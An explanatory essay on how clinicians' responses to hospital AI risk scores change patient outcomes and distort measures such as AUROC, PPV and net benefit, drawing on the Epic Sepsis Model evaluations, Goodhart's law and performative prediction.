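# How clinicians' responses to AI risk scores change patient outcomes and distort measures of the scores' value

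## How a risk score changes care, and how its value is measured

A hospital risk score is a number expressing a patient's chance of a bad event within a set time, such as septic shock in the next six hours or death before discharge. An automated system calculates it from data already in the electronic record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age, and updates it as new data arrive. Some scores are sums of points that a nurse could add up on paper, while others come from machine-learning models trained on the records of many thousands of past patients. By 2024 about seven in ten American hospitals had predictive models running in their record systems, and nearly all of these hospitals used them to predict how inpatients would fare.

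A risk score can help a patient only if staff act on it. When they do, they watch some patients more closely and others less, and start treatments that they would otherwise have started later or never. These responses change patients' outcomes. Evaluators use the same outcomes to check whether the score was right, so the responses also distort the evidence of how useful the score is.

### From a number to an outcome

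A percentage alone does not specify what a nurse should do, so hospitals usually set a threshold and alert staff to "flagged" patients, whose scores cross it. Care protocols often specify a set action for flagged patients, such as a more aggressive therapy (van Amsterdam et al., 2025, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*).

The choice of threshold is a medical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains it in terms of the errors clinicians will accept. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for every true one, because a 10% risk equals odds of one to nine. Clinicians can reasonably choose different thresholds. For a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, discussions with clinicians from different countries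 produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. The same score can therefore produce very different numbers of alerts, depending on who sets the threshold.

After the alert fires, someone has to see it, believe it and act on it, and the action has to work. The alert may reach a doctor who is busy in an operating theatre, which is one reason some hospitals have another person relay it. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision support and the prediction of adverse events* (2025), a review, describes studies in which a nurse passed on the data behind automated warnings to the rapid response team, which attends deteriorating patients on ordinary wards. A clinician who has seen the alert then weighs it against the condition of the patient, who may look perfectly well. Acting on it takes staff and sometimes an intensive care bed. Treatment must also be able to prevent the event in the time that remains.

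*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a risk score prompts treatment that prevents the predicted harm. A model forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in ward patients with sepsis, the body's damaging response to infection. Clinicians see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. The paper stresses that this result depends heavily on whether clinicians follow the recommendation, whether the alert suits the way they work, and whether it comes when they can use it.

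### The accuracy measures

This section defines the usual measures using a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients. At first the score runs silently, meaning the system computes and stores it but no clinician sees it. The score puts 200 patients at 30% risk, above the threshold, and the other 800 at 5%, below it.

| | Patients | Had the event | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (30% risk) | 200 | 60 | 140 |
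| Unflagged (5% risk) | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the score flagged (60 of 100, or 60%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it did not flag (760 of 900, or 84%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event (60 of 200, or 30%). Van Calster and colleagues point out that sensitivity is conditional on the outcome, whereas PPV is conditional on the flag, which is what a clinician sees first. PPV also depends on how common the event is. On a ward with 50 events per 1,000 patients instead of 100, a flag with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 17%.

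The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient who has the event scored higher than a random patient who does not, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ward has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with the event and one without. Only the patient with the event was flagged in 45,600 pairs (60 × 760), and only the patient without it was flagged in 5,600 (40 × 140). The remaining 38,800 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (45,600 + 19,400) / 90,000, or about 0.72. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The score behind a flag usually has more than two levels, and its AUROC is then usually higher than the flag's.

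Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The score in the example is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the patients given a 30% risk had the event, as did 5% of those given a 5% risk. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, since it depends only on how the score ranks patients. If every risk on the ward were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.72, but no patient would cross any sensible threshold.

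Scores in real use can perform much worse than the invented score. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, cites a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial score that hundreds of American hospitals have used. At one large academic centre, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and produced alerts in 18% of hospital stays.

### Measured value and patient benefit

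Hospitals judge a deployed score by figures such as these, and often also by the share of alerts that staff respond to or by death rates before and after the launch. The score's measured value is the value that such figures indicate. It is distinct from patient benefit, which is the difference in patients' outcomes between care with the score and care without it.

Van Calster and colleagues insist that good discrimination (a high AUROC) and good calibration cannot by themselves show that a hospital should use a model, and that no AUROC marks the point at which a model becomes useful. They recommend adding net benefit, which subtracts false alarms, weighted by the harm they do, from true ones. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a true one, so the flag in the example has a net benefit of (60 − 140/9) / 1,000, or about 0.044. That is higher than flagging nobody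 or flagging everybody, which both have a net benefit of zero (for everybody, 100 − 900/9 = 0).

That is an improvement on AUROC because it accounts for the consequences of errors, but it still counts every true alarm as though it led to the right action. Suppose the alerts are switched on, and staff see them in time for 50 of the 60 flagged patients who were heading for an event. They take the alert seriously for 40 and act for 30, and the action averts the event in 10. The benefit is then 10 events averted per 1,000 patients, less any harm to the 140 flagged patients who received attention, and perhaps antibiotics or fluids, that they did not need. The benefit is smaller still if an experienced nurse would have caught some of the 10 without the alert. The score's sensitivity of 60% and AUROC of 0.72 do not determine how many alerts staff act on or how many events they avert. A rival score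 with an AUROC of 0.80 would avert no events if its alerts came too late for treatment. Yet van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that models are usually written into care protocols because of their accuracy in validation studies.

### Goodhart's law

The ward's figures came from a period when no clinician saw the score, and they may not hold once clinicians use it. Economists have met the same problem. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money the British public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank took this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending and relying on interest rates instead, which it did in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down, with lending and the money supply growing far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. In his memoir,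 *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), he attributes much of this to the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better rates. He had also noticed that such relations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst breakdown almost always came in whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

Goodhart stated his law in a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 conference paper, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", which is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities.

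Goodhart's older wording suits risk scores better than Strathern's, which needs a target and brings to mind people who game their numbers. Goodhart's needs only someone who relies on a regularity and, by relying on it, changes the conditions that produced it. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) traces the two ideas to different origins. The social scientist Donald Campbell saw that people exploit the metrics by which others judge them, while Goodhart worried that inferences about a system break down when its rules change.

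A finer division comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, who concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought on by optimisation, of the statistical relation between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four variants:

- **Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest values of the proxy also selects for favourable noise. A hospital that tries ten scores on a small sample and buys the one with the highest AUROC should expect some disappointment, whatever its staff do.
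- **Extremal.** A relation learned on ordinary cases fails at extreme values. The very top of a score's range, where its developers had few patients to learn from, is an obvious place to worry about.
- **Causal.** Whoever uses the proxy intervenes in the system, and the intervention changes the relation.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims exploits the proxy. If managers rewarded wards for answering alerts quickly, staff could dismiss each alert within seconds and carry on as before.

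All four can occur in a hospital, but the causal variant matters most here. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one place alter the wind, so a model that was correct before they were built no longer holds there. The same can happen on a ward without anyone gaming the score. Illness drives both the readings that go into the score and the event it predicts. While clinicians ignored the score, 30% of flagged patients had the event. Once clinicians treat those patients because of the flag, the illness takes a different course and the 30% need not hold. Machine learning researchers call a prediction's effect on the outcome it predicts performativity. This effect can make the outcome less likely or more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast a readmission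 score that prevents readmission by prompting follow-up care with a mortality score that leads doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies.

In other respects the label fits badly. In Goodhart's example, the broken relation was bad for the Bank of England, which had been relying on it. A hospital that flags patients for septic shock wants the relation between flag and shock to break, because if it held, the alerts would have prevented nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an intervention of this kind need not make the overall outcome worse, but the word "collapse" suggests a failure. The score may still be a good estimate of what would happen to a patient if staff did not intervene, but the hospital can no longer check that estimate against its records, because staff act on the alerts. The label does fit in its usual, unwelcome sense when a hospital uses the score's PPV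 or alert response rate as a proxy for patient benefit. A hospital that chooses and keeps its scores by these figures is relying on a relation between the figures and patient benefit that its own clinicians are changing.

### Where attention goes

The figures depend on how clinicians divide their attention, meaning the time, checks, tests and thought they give each patient. Flagged patients may get more attention, as when a nurse takes their vital signs every hour instead of every four and a doctor comes sooner. Unflagged patients may get less, either because staff are busy with the flagged ones or because they take the absence of an alert as reassurance and check less (complacency). After many unhelpful alerts (140 out of every 200 on the invented ward), staff may respond less to all of them, which is called alert fatigue. Closer attention also tends to bring more testing, which records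 more events. For example, a doctor who orders a blood test because of the flag may diagnose sepsis in a patient who would otherwise have recovered undiagnosed. The score's PPV then rises although no patient is sicker. These effects can all occur on the same ward in the same week, and they do not all move the figures in the same direction.

People disagree about a score's value partly because they weigh these shifts differently. Some hold that a score that ranks patients more accurately is more valuable because it leads staff to treat the right ones more often. Others argue that a useful score lowers its own measured accuracy, because a correct alert counts as a false alarm when staff prevent the event. Others worry that clinicians who rely on the score watch unflagged patients less closely than they otherwise would. A fourth group thinks the benefit lies in directing attention, so even a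 mediocre score can help if it brings someone to a bedside sooner.

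## The view that a score's value follows from its accuracy

People who judge scores by their accuracy argue that an alert has to fire for the right patient before clinicians' response to it can help. On the invented ward, the score missed 40 of the 100 patients who went on to have the event, and staff could not help those 40 by answering alerts, however diligently they did so. A score with no information would do much worse. If it flagged 200 patients at random, only about 20 would be heading for an event, and staff would spend most of their extra attention on the other 180. Accuracy therefore limits how many patients can benefit from the alerts, though it doesn't guarantee that any will.

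Measuring accuracy also costs little, because a hospital needs only the stored scores and its records of what happened to the patients. It can run the check without showing clinicians the scores, and so can reject a bad product before it harms anyone. A trial of patient benefit costs far more, and few hospitals could run one for every score they buy.

Regular checks can also catch a score that stops working. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists a case from the COVID-19 pandemic in which sepsis alerts rose by 43% and staff temporarily switched the model off. Accuracy is a modest standard, but the same review cites an estimate that only about 10% of clinical prediction models are ever externally validated, meaning tested on patients from a different place or period than those the developers used. The review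 also found that few reports of deployed models describe any continuing monitoring.

### Net benefit

A careful defender of this view would use other measures alongside AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures and recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot showing how predicted risks are distributed in patients with and without the event, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. They warn against 15 of the 32, mostly because a model with the wrong probabilities can score better on them than a model with the right ones. Several of these measures got worse when they recalibrated their ovarian tumour model so that its risks better matched the observed rates.

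Net benefit comes closest to a measure of value. The formula in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* is:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p), where TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients and p the threshold risk at which a clinician would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer needs an exchange rate to subtract costs in euros from revenue in dollars, and p/(1 − p) is the exchange rate between false alarms and true ones.

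The flag on the invented ward, with its net benefit of 0.044 at a 10% threshold, is worth as much as one that picked out 44 patients per 1,000, all of them heading for the event, with no false alarms. Because clinicians differ in their thresholds, analysts repeat the calculation over a range of them and plot the results, which is why they call the method decision curve analysis. Keeping the same 200 patients flagged throughout gives these values:

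| Threshold | False alarms accepted per true one | Use the flag | Flag everybody | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.025 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0 | −0.286 | 0 |

Acting on the flag is the best of the three options for any threshold between 5% and 30%, because 5% of unflagged patients and 30% of flagged patients had the event. A clinician who would act on a 4% risk should act on all patients, and one who would act only above 35% should act on none.

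Net benefit can show harm that AUROC does not. Vickers and colleagues cite a model for deciding which men with a raised PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) should have a biopsy. The model underestimated the risk of cancer, and using it had a lower net benefit than giving every such man a biopsy.

The formula accounts for how well treatment works only through the threshold, as Vickers and colleagues explain. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is then worth giving only to people whose risk is at least 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. Anyone who calculates net benefit has therefore assumed something about what happens after the alert. Vickers and colleagues accept that the method simplifies, and suggest that a fuller decision analysis may be unnecessary when the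 result is clear, such as no benefit at all, but may be needed when it is equivocal. This makes net benefit more convincing as a reason to reject a score than as proof that a score helps.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known evaluation of this kind is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the study mentioned earlier that found an AUROC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic's own documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic, which supplies record systems to a large share of American hospitals, built this first version of the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The study tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between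 December 2018 and October 2019, with the model scoring patients every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

At a score threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert had the clearest chance of improving on ordinary care for this group. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, about 60% of them received timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves nearly 700 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment.

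Accounts differ on how much work the alerts would have created. At a PPV of 12%, staff would assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, gave that figure. Healthcare Innovation put the number at 15 if alerts fired only the first time a patient crossed the threshold. The number rose to 109 if staff reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

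The net benefit calculation used for the ward also works for the Michigan counts. Sepsis occurred in 12% of flagged stays and about 5% of the rest, so the alert has a higher net benefit than flagging everybody or flagging nobody only for clinicians whose threshold lies between those figures, which means accepting somewhere between 7 and 17 false alarms for each true one. A team willing to accept only five would do better to ignore the alert.

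Epic replied mainly that the study used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. In the statement Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic added that each health system needs to set thresholds for each type of user, and that the study had left out the tuning that should come before deployment.

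The objection about thresholds is fair for PPV and alert burden, but it can't explain the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the two-thirds the model already missed. When a later study found that the model's alerts came late, Epic objected that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers did, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Both objections may be right, in which case a sensitivity or PPV measured at one hospital's threshold is a poor guide to what another hospital will see.

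Singh gave a different explanation for the gap in AUROC. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently, but he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. He said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. Because an AUROC measures a score against a particular definition of the event, a hospital comparing two products needs to know that the developers used the same one.

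Epic also said that, in real-time use, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Wong, Otles and colleagues had cited the same 183 patients as a sign of weakness, because these were only 7% of the sepsis cases. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Epic did not dispute the accuracy figures in either reply. It defended the model by its possible benefit to patients, which an AUROC does not measure.

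Later evidence suggests Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the average AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for the unplanned readmission model, 0.76 for the end-of-life care index and 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. The first three averages fell below Epic's reported confidence intervals. Results varied a good deal between studies, and the researchers concluded that hospitals should validate these tools locally and choose their own thresholds.

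Epic replied that it already gave customers this advice and that most of the studies concerned first-generation models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for Epic's updated sepsis model, which hospitals can refit to their own patients. But more than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

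This episode is probably the best argument for the accuracy view. An inexpensive check of existing records exposed a weak product that hundreds of hospitals had already installed, and Epic soon offered a better one. But a single figure doesn't fully describe a model's accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updated model had an AUROC of 0.86 when the calculation used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when it counted every prediction separately.

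### What guidelines and regulators require

Most official requirements also concern performance. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, covers what published studies of prediction models should include. It does not require hospitals to monitor the scores they use. Wong, Otles and colleagues attributed the spread of sepsis models partly to "loose federal regulations" in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device and requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. In draft guidance of January 2025, it encouraged makers of AI devices to plan to monitor performance after launch, but such guidance is not binding. In September 2025, the agency was still asking the public how best to measure these devices in real use.

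Hospital risk scores come under the EU's medical device law, so the European Medicines Agency, which regulates medicines, has little say over them. The law requires manufacturers to show a clinical benefit and to keep collecting clinical data after launch. But it defines benefit broadly, including outcomes related to diagnosis and improvements in how clinicians manage patients, so a manufacturer need not always show that fewer patients die or deteriorate.

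The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with how people respond to a system. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's advice, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence. Article 15 covers feedback loops in which a system that keeps learning after launch takes in data that its own outputs have biased. That wording doesn't cover a fixed score that changes the outcomes used to judge it, because the score isn't learning. Article 72 requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life. As passed, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. None of these articles requires anyone to compare patients' outcomes with and without the score.

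### The assumption of a fixed response

Inferring a score's value from its accuracy requires assuming that clinicians respond to a given score in a fixed way. On the invented ward, 60 correct alerts averted 10 events, or one for every six alerts. If that ratio held for every score, a second score with 90 correct alerts and no more false ones would avert 15 events, and the hospital could choose between the two on accuracy alone. Net benefit depends on the same assumption, because the threshold already includes a fixed estimate of how much good the response does. If nurses who have seen 140 false alarms start to answer fewer alerts, patients benefit less, but the calculated net benefit stays at 0.044.

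The view also holds only if clinicians' responses leave the accuracy figures unchanged. The Michigan evaluation of the first model probably meets this condition, because clinicians were not acting on the alerts it assessed. Epic complained that the configuration was hypothetical for this reason. Monitoring after launch lacks this safeguard, because staff can act on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues, for example, collected their figures for the updated model while its alerts were reaching staff. Van Calster and colleagues say that their guidance does not address prediction under hypothetical interventions, such as what a patient's risk would be if nobody treated them. A hospital that tracks a live score's AUROC and PPV, and takes a fall in either as a sign that the score has got worse, is assuming that its own staff did not cause the fall by treating the patients the score flagged.

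## The view that a useful score spoils its own accuracy figures

Staff who treat flagged patients well can lower a live score's AUROC and PPV. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) made this argument in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, and Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) restate and extend it in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims…*. Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, patients' readings no longer relate to outcomes as they did in the records used to build the model, so its measured performance gets worse. On this view, a fall in accuracy after launch may be a sign of benefit, and later work has added that a rise may be a sign of harm.

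### How prevention lowers the figures

Suppose the invented ward switches its alerts on, and the treatment that follows cuts flagged patients' risk from 30% to 15%. Of the 200 flagged patients, 30 now have the event instead of 60. Care for the 800 unflagged patients stays the same, and 40 of them have the event, as before. The alerts have averted 30 events, yet PPV has fallen from 30% to 15% and the AUROC from 0.72 to about 0.62. The score also looks badly calibrated, since it still predicts a 30% risk for flagged patients.

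Sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 43% even though the score misses the same 40 patients as before. Those 40 are now a larger share of all events because fewer flagged patients have events.

More effective treatment would make the figures worse still. If r is the share of flagged patients who have the event, then on this ward

sensitivity = 200r / (200r + 40)

specificity = 760 / (960 − 200r)

and the AUROC is the average of the two. Both fall as r falls. If treatment brought flagged patients down to the same 5% risk as everyone else, the alerts would avert 50 events and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. If treatment worked every time, the alerts would avert all 60 events. The score would then have a PPV and a sensitivity of zero and an AUROC of about 0.40.

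Net benefit also falls when treatment halves the risk, from 0.044 to 0.011 at a 10% threshold and from 0.025 to about −0.013 at a 20% threshold. An analyst using the live data would therefore advise a clinician with a 20% threshold to ignore an alert that is averting 30 events.

An alert is unlikely to halve the risk of every flagged patient. Under the more cautious assumptions used earlier for this ward, staff averted only 10 events. PPV would then fall to 25% and the AUROC to about 0.70, which a hospital could easily attribute to a different mix of patients. Prevention is therefore a weak explanation for a very low AUROC unless separate evidence shows that the treatment works extremely well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that prevention may change how we interpret results such as the Michigan evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, but that seems unlikely because clinicians were not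 acting on the alerts that the Michigan team assessed.

Even a modest fall in measured accuracy can matter if it leads a hospital to drop a useful score. Balcarcel and colleagues worry about this with their low blood pressure alert for patients with sepsis. When treatment prevents the predicted drop in pressure, the model seems to have overestimated the risk, and clinicians may stop trusting it. The models that prompt the most effective treatment could end up with the lowest measured accuracy. They recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice, because poor accuracy alongside close adherence could be a sign of success. It could also mean staff are following bad advice, so adherence records help only when there is some other reason to think the treatment works.

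Sperrin and colleagues raise the further problem that a model built from past records predicts what happened to similar patients under the care they received. If doctors treated a certain kind of patient early and well, few of those patients came to harm, and the model will predict a low risk for similar new patients. A clinician who trusts that prediction may withhold the treatment that kept the risk low. Lenert and colleagues had proposed including treatments in the model. Sperrin and colleagues reply that this is not enough, because a clinician deciding whether to treat needs to know the patient's risk if nobody intervenes.

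### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general machine learning framework for predictions that change what they predict. Developers usually look for model parameters θ that give small errors on data from a fixed distribution D. For a risk score, D describes how often each combination of patient features and outcome occurs. In performative prediction, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a new distribution, D(θ). The rule that links each model to its distribution is called the "distribution map".

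The ward has two such distributions. When the score runs silently, 30% of flagged patients have the event, and when the alerts are on, 15% do. The same score has an AUROC of 0.72 on the first distribution and 0.62 on the second, and both figures are correct.

Perdomo and colleagues define a model's performative risk as its average error on the data that result from its own deployment:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

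Here Z is a patient's features and outcome, and ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened. The symbol θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the patients' outcomes. Their illustration is a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and on the prediction:

predicted chance of heads = 1/2 + θX

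actual chance of heads = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The coin's own bias is μ, and ε is how strongly the prediction pulls the outcome towards itself. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. A model with θ = 0.25 is exactly right after deployment. When X is 1, it predicts 75%, and 75% of tosses come up heads. But a model with θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, has the lowest performative risk. When X is 1, it predicts 83%, although the actual chance is 77%. Exaggerating the prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error in the stated probability.

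That result should concern hospitals, because performative risk counts prediction errors without regard to whether patients recover or die. A mortality score could achieve a low performative risk by making deaths more predictable, including by causing some. The framework explains why the accuracy figures change, but it doesn't provide a measure of patient benefit.

Many of the standard examples involve people who resent a prediction or try to exploit it, such as loan applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a bank's model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a case much closer to a hospital alert. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The districts want these predictions to turn out wrong, so they have trouble checking whether the predictions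 were any good.

The framework fits hospitals imperfectly. Its basic form assumes that the distribution map never changes, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution. But nurses who have answered six months of false alarms may respond differently from nurses in their first week with the score, even though θ is the same. Much of the early theory also assumed that outcomes respond weakly and smoothly to changes in a model. Alert thresholds can violate that assumption. If the ward's threshold were 29.5%, a revision that lowered the top risk from 30% to 29% would remove the flag from all 200 patients at once. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) removes this restriction.

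### When patients do worse and the figures improve

Predictions are self-defeating when they lead people to prevent the predicted event. They can also be self-fulfilling, when people's responses make them come true.

Suppose ward staff take the flag to mean that a patient is beyond help. They give flagged patients less treatment than before, and these patients' risk rises from 30% to 40%. Now 80 of the 200 have the event instead of 60, so the score's accuracy figures improve even though it has led staff to harm 20 more patients.

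| | Score runs silently | Staff treat flagged patients | Staff give up on flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per 1,000 patients | 100 | 70 | 120 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.067 |

A hospital that compared three wards by any of the last four rows would rank them in the wrong order.

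Few clinicians would give up on a patient because of a sepsis alert, but some scores help doctors decide whom not to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Balcarcel and colleagues give an intensive care example involving ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body of a patient whose lungs have failed. ECMO is scarce and has serious complications, so a hospital might reasonably decide not to offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If a model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as predicted.

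That death counts in the model's favour, although it doesn't show whether ECMO would have worked. If ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not find out, because it would no longer be offering it to them. Developers may also later retrain the model on records that include these deaths. The underlying mistake is to treat a high risk of death as a low chance of benefiting from treatment. A patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant may well have both, but a stem-cell recipient may be very likely to die and still have much to gain from ECMO.

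Past neglect can start the same process. If a group of patients has historically received poor care, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them. As van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, doctors who then withhold effective treatment because of these predictions continue the neglect, and the model remains accurate.

### When a rise in AUROC means harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* generalizes these examples using a deliberately simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, X, and either get a treatment or don't. Before doctors have the model, they treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The outcome can be bad, such as a heart attack, or good, such as surviving a year, so the setting covers both alerts and rationing.

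Two definitions do most of the work:

- A model is **harmful** to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. For a bad outcome Y, this means that the chance of Y given X is higher after deployment than before.
- A model, together with its threshold, is **self-fulfilling** if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before.

This use of "self-fulfilling" is wider than the ordinary one, because it includes a model that changes nothing and even one that helps patients while its AUROC rises. A model that meets both definitions is the dangerous case, because a hospital watching the AUROC would see no reason to intervene.

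The paper's main example concerns palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been giving the treatment to everyone, but wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those who will probably live longest, because it reasons that the side effects are easier to justify for them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the only patients still treated are those who do not benefit.

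In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. If the fast-growing group goes without radiotherapy, only 25 of them survive, while survival in the slow-growing group is unchanged. The AUROC rises to 0.68 even though 15 more patients have died.

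People who judge scores by accuracy can answer the self-defeating cases with figures from before launch, when nobody was acting on the score, but they can't answer this case that way because the model was also accurate before launch. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in their setting neither the AUROC before deployment nor success in external validation determines whether a policy based on the model will help.

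The proof depends on only one group's care changing. For a two-valued feature, such as the ward's flag, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If outcomes change in just one group, sensitivity and specificity move in the same direction, so the AUROC rises when the difference in outcomes between the groups widens and falls when it narrows. The difference can widen because patients with a poor outlook are doing worse or because patients with a good outlook are doing better. An evaluator can't tell which without knowing whose care changed.

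| New policy | Treated before | Whose care changes | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high-risk patients | No one | High-risk patients gain treatment | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat high-risk patients | Everyone | Low-risk patients lose treatment | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat low-risk patients | Everyone | High-risk patients lose treatment | Harmful | Beneficial |
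| Treat low-risk patients | No one | Low-risk patients gain treatment | Beneficial | Harmful |

The ward where staff treat flagged patients belongs in the top row, while the ward where staff give up on flagged patients belongs in the third row with the radiotherapy centre.

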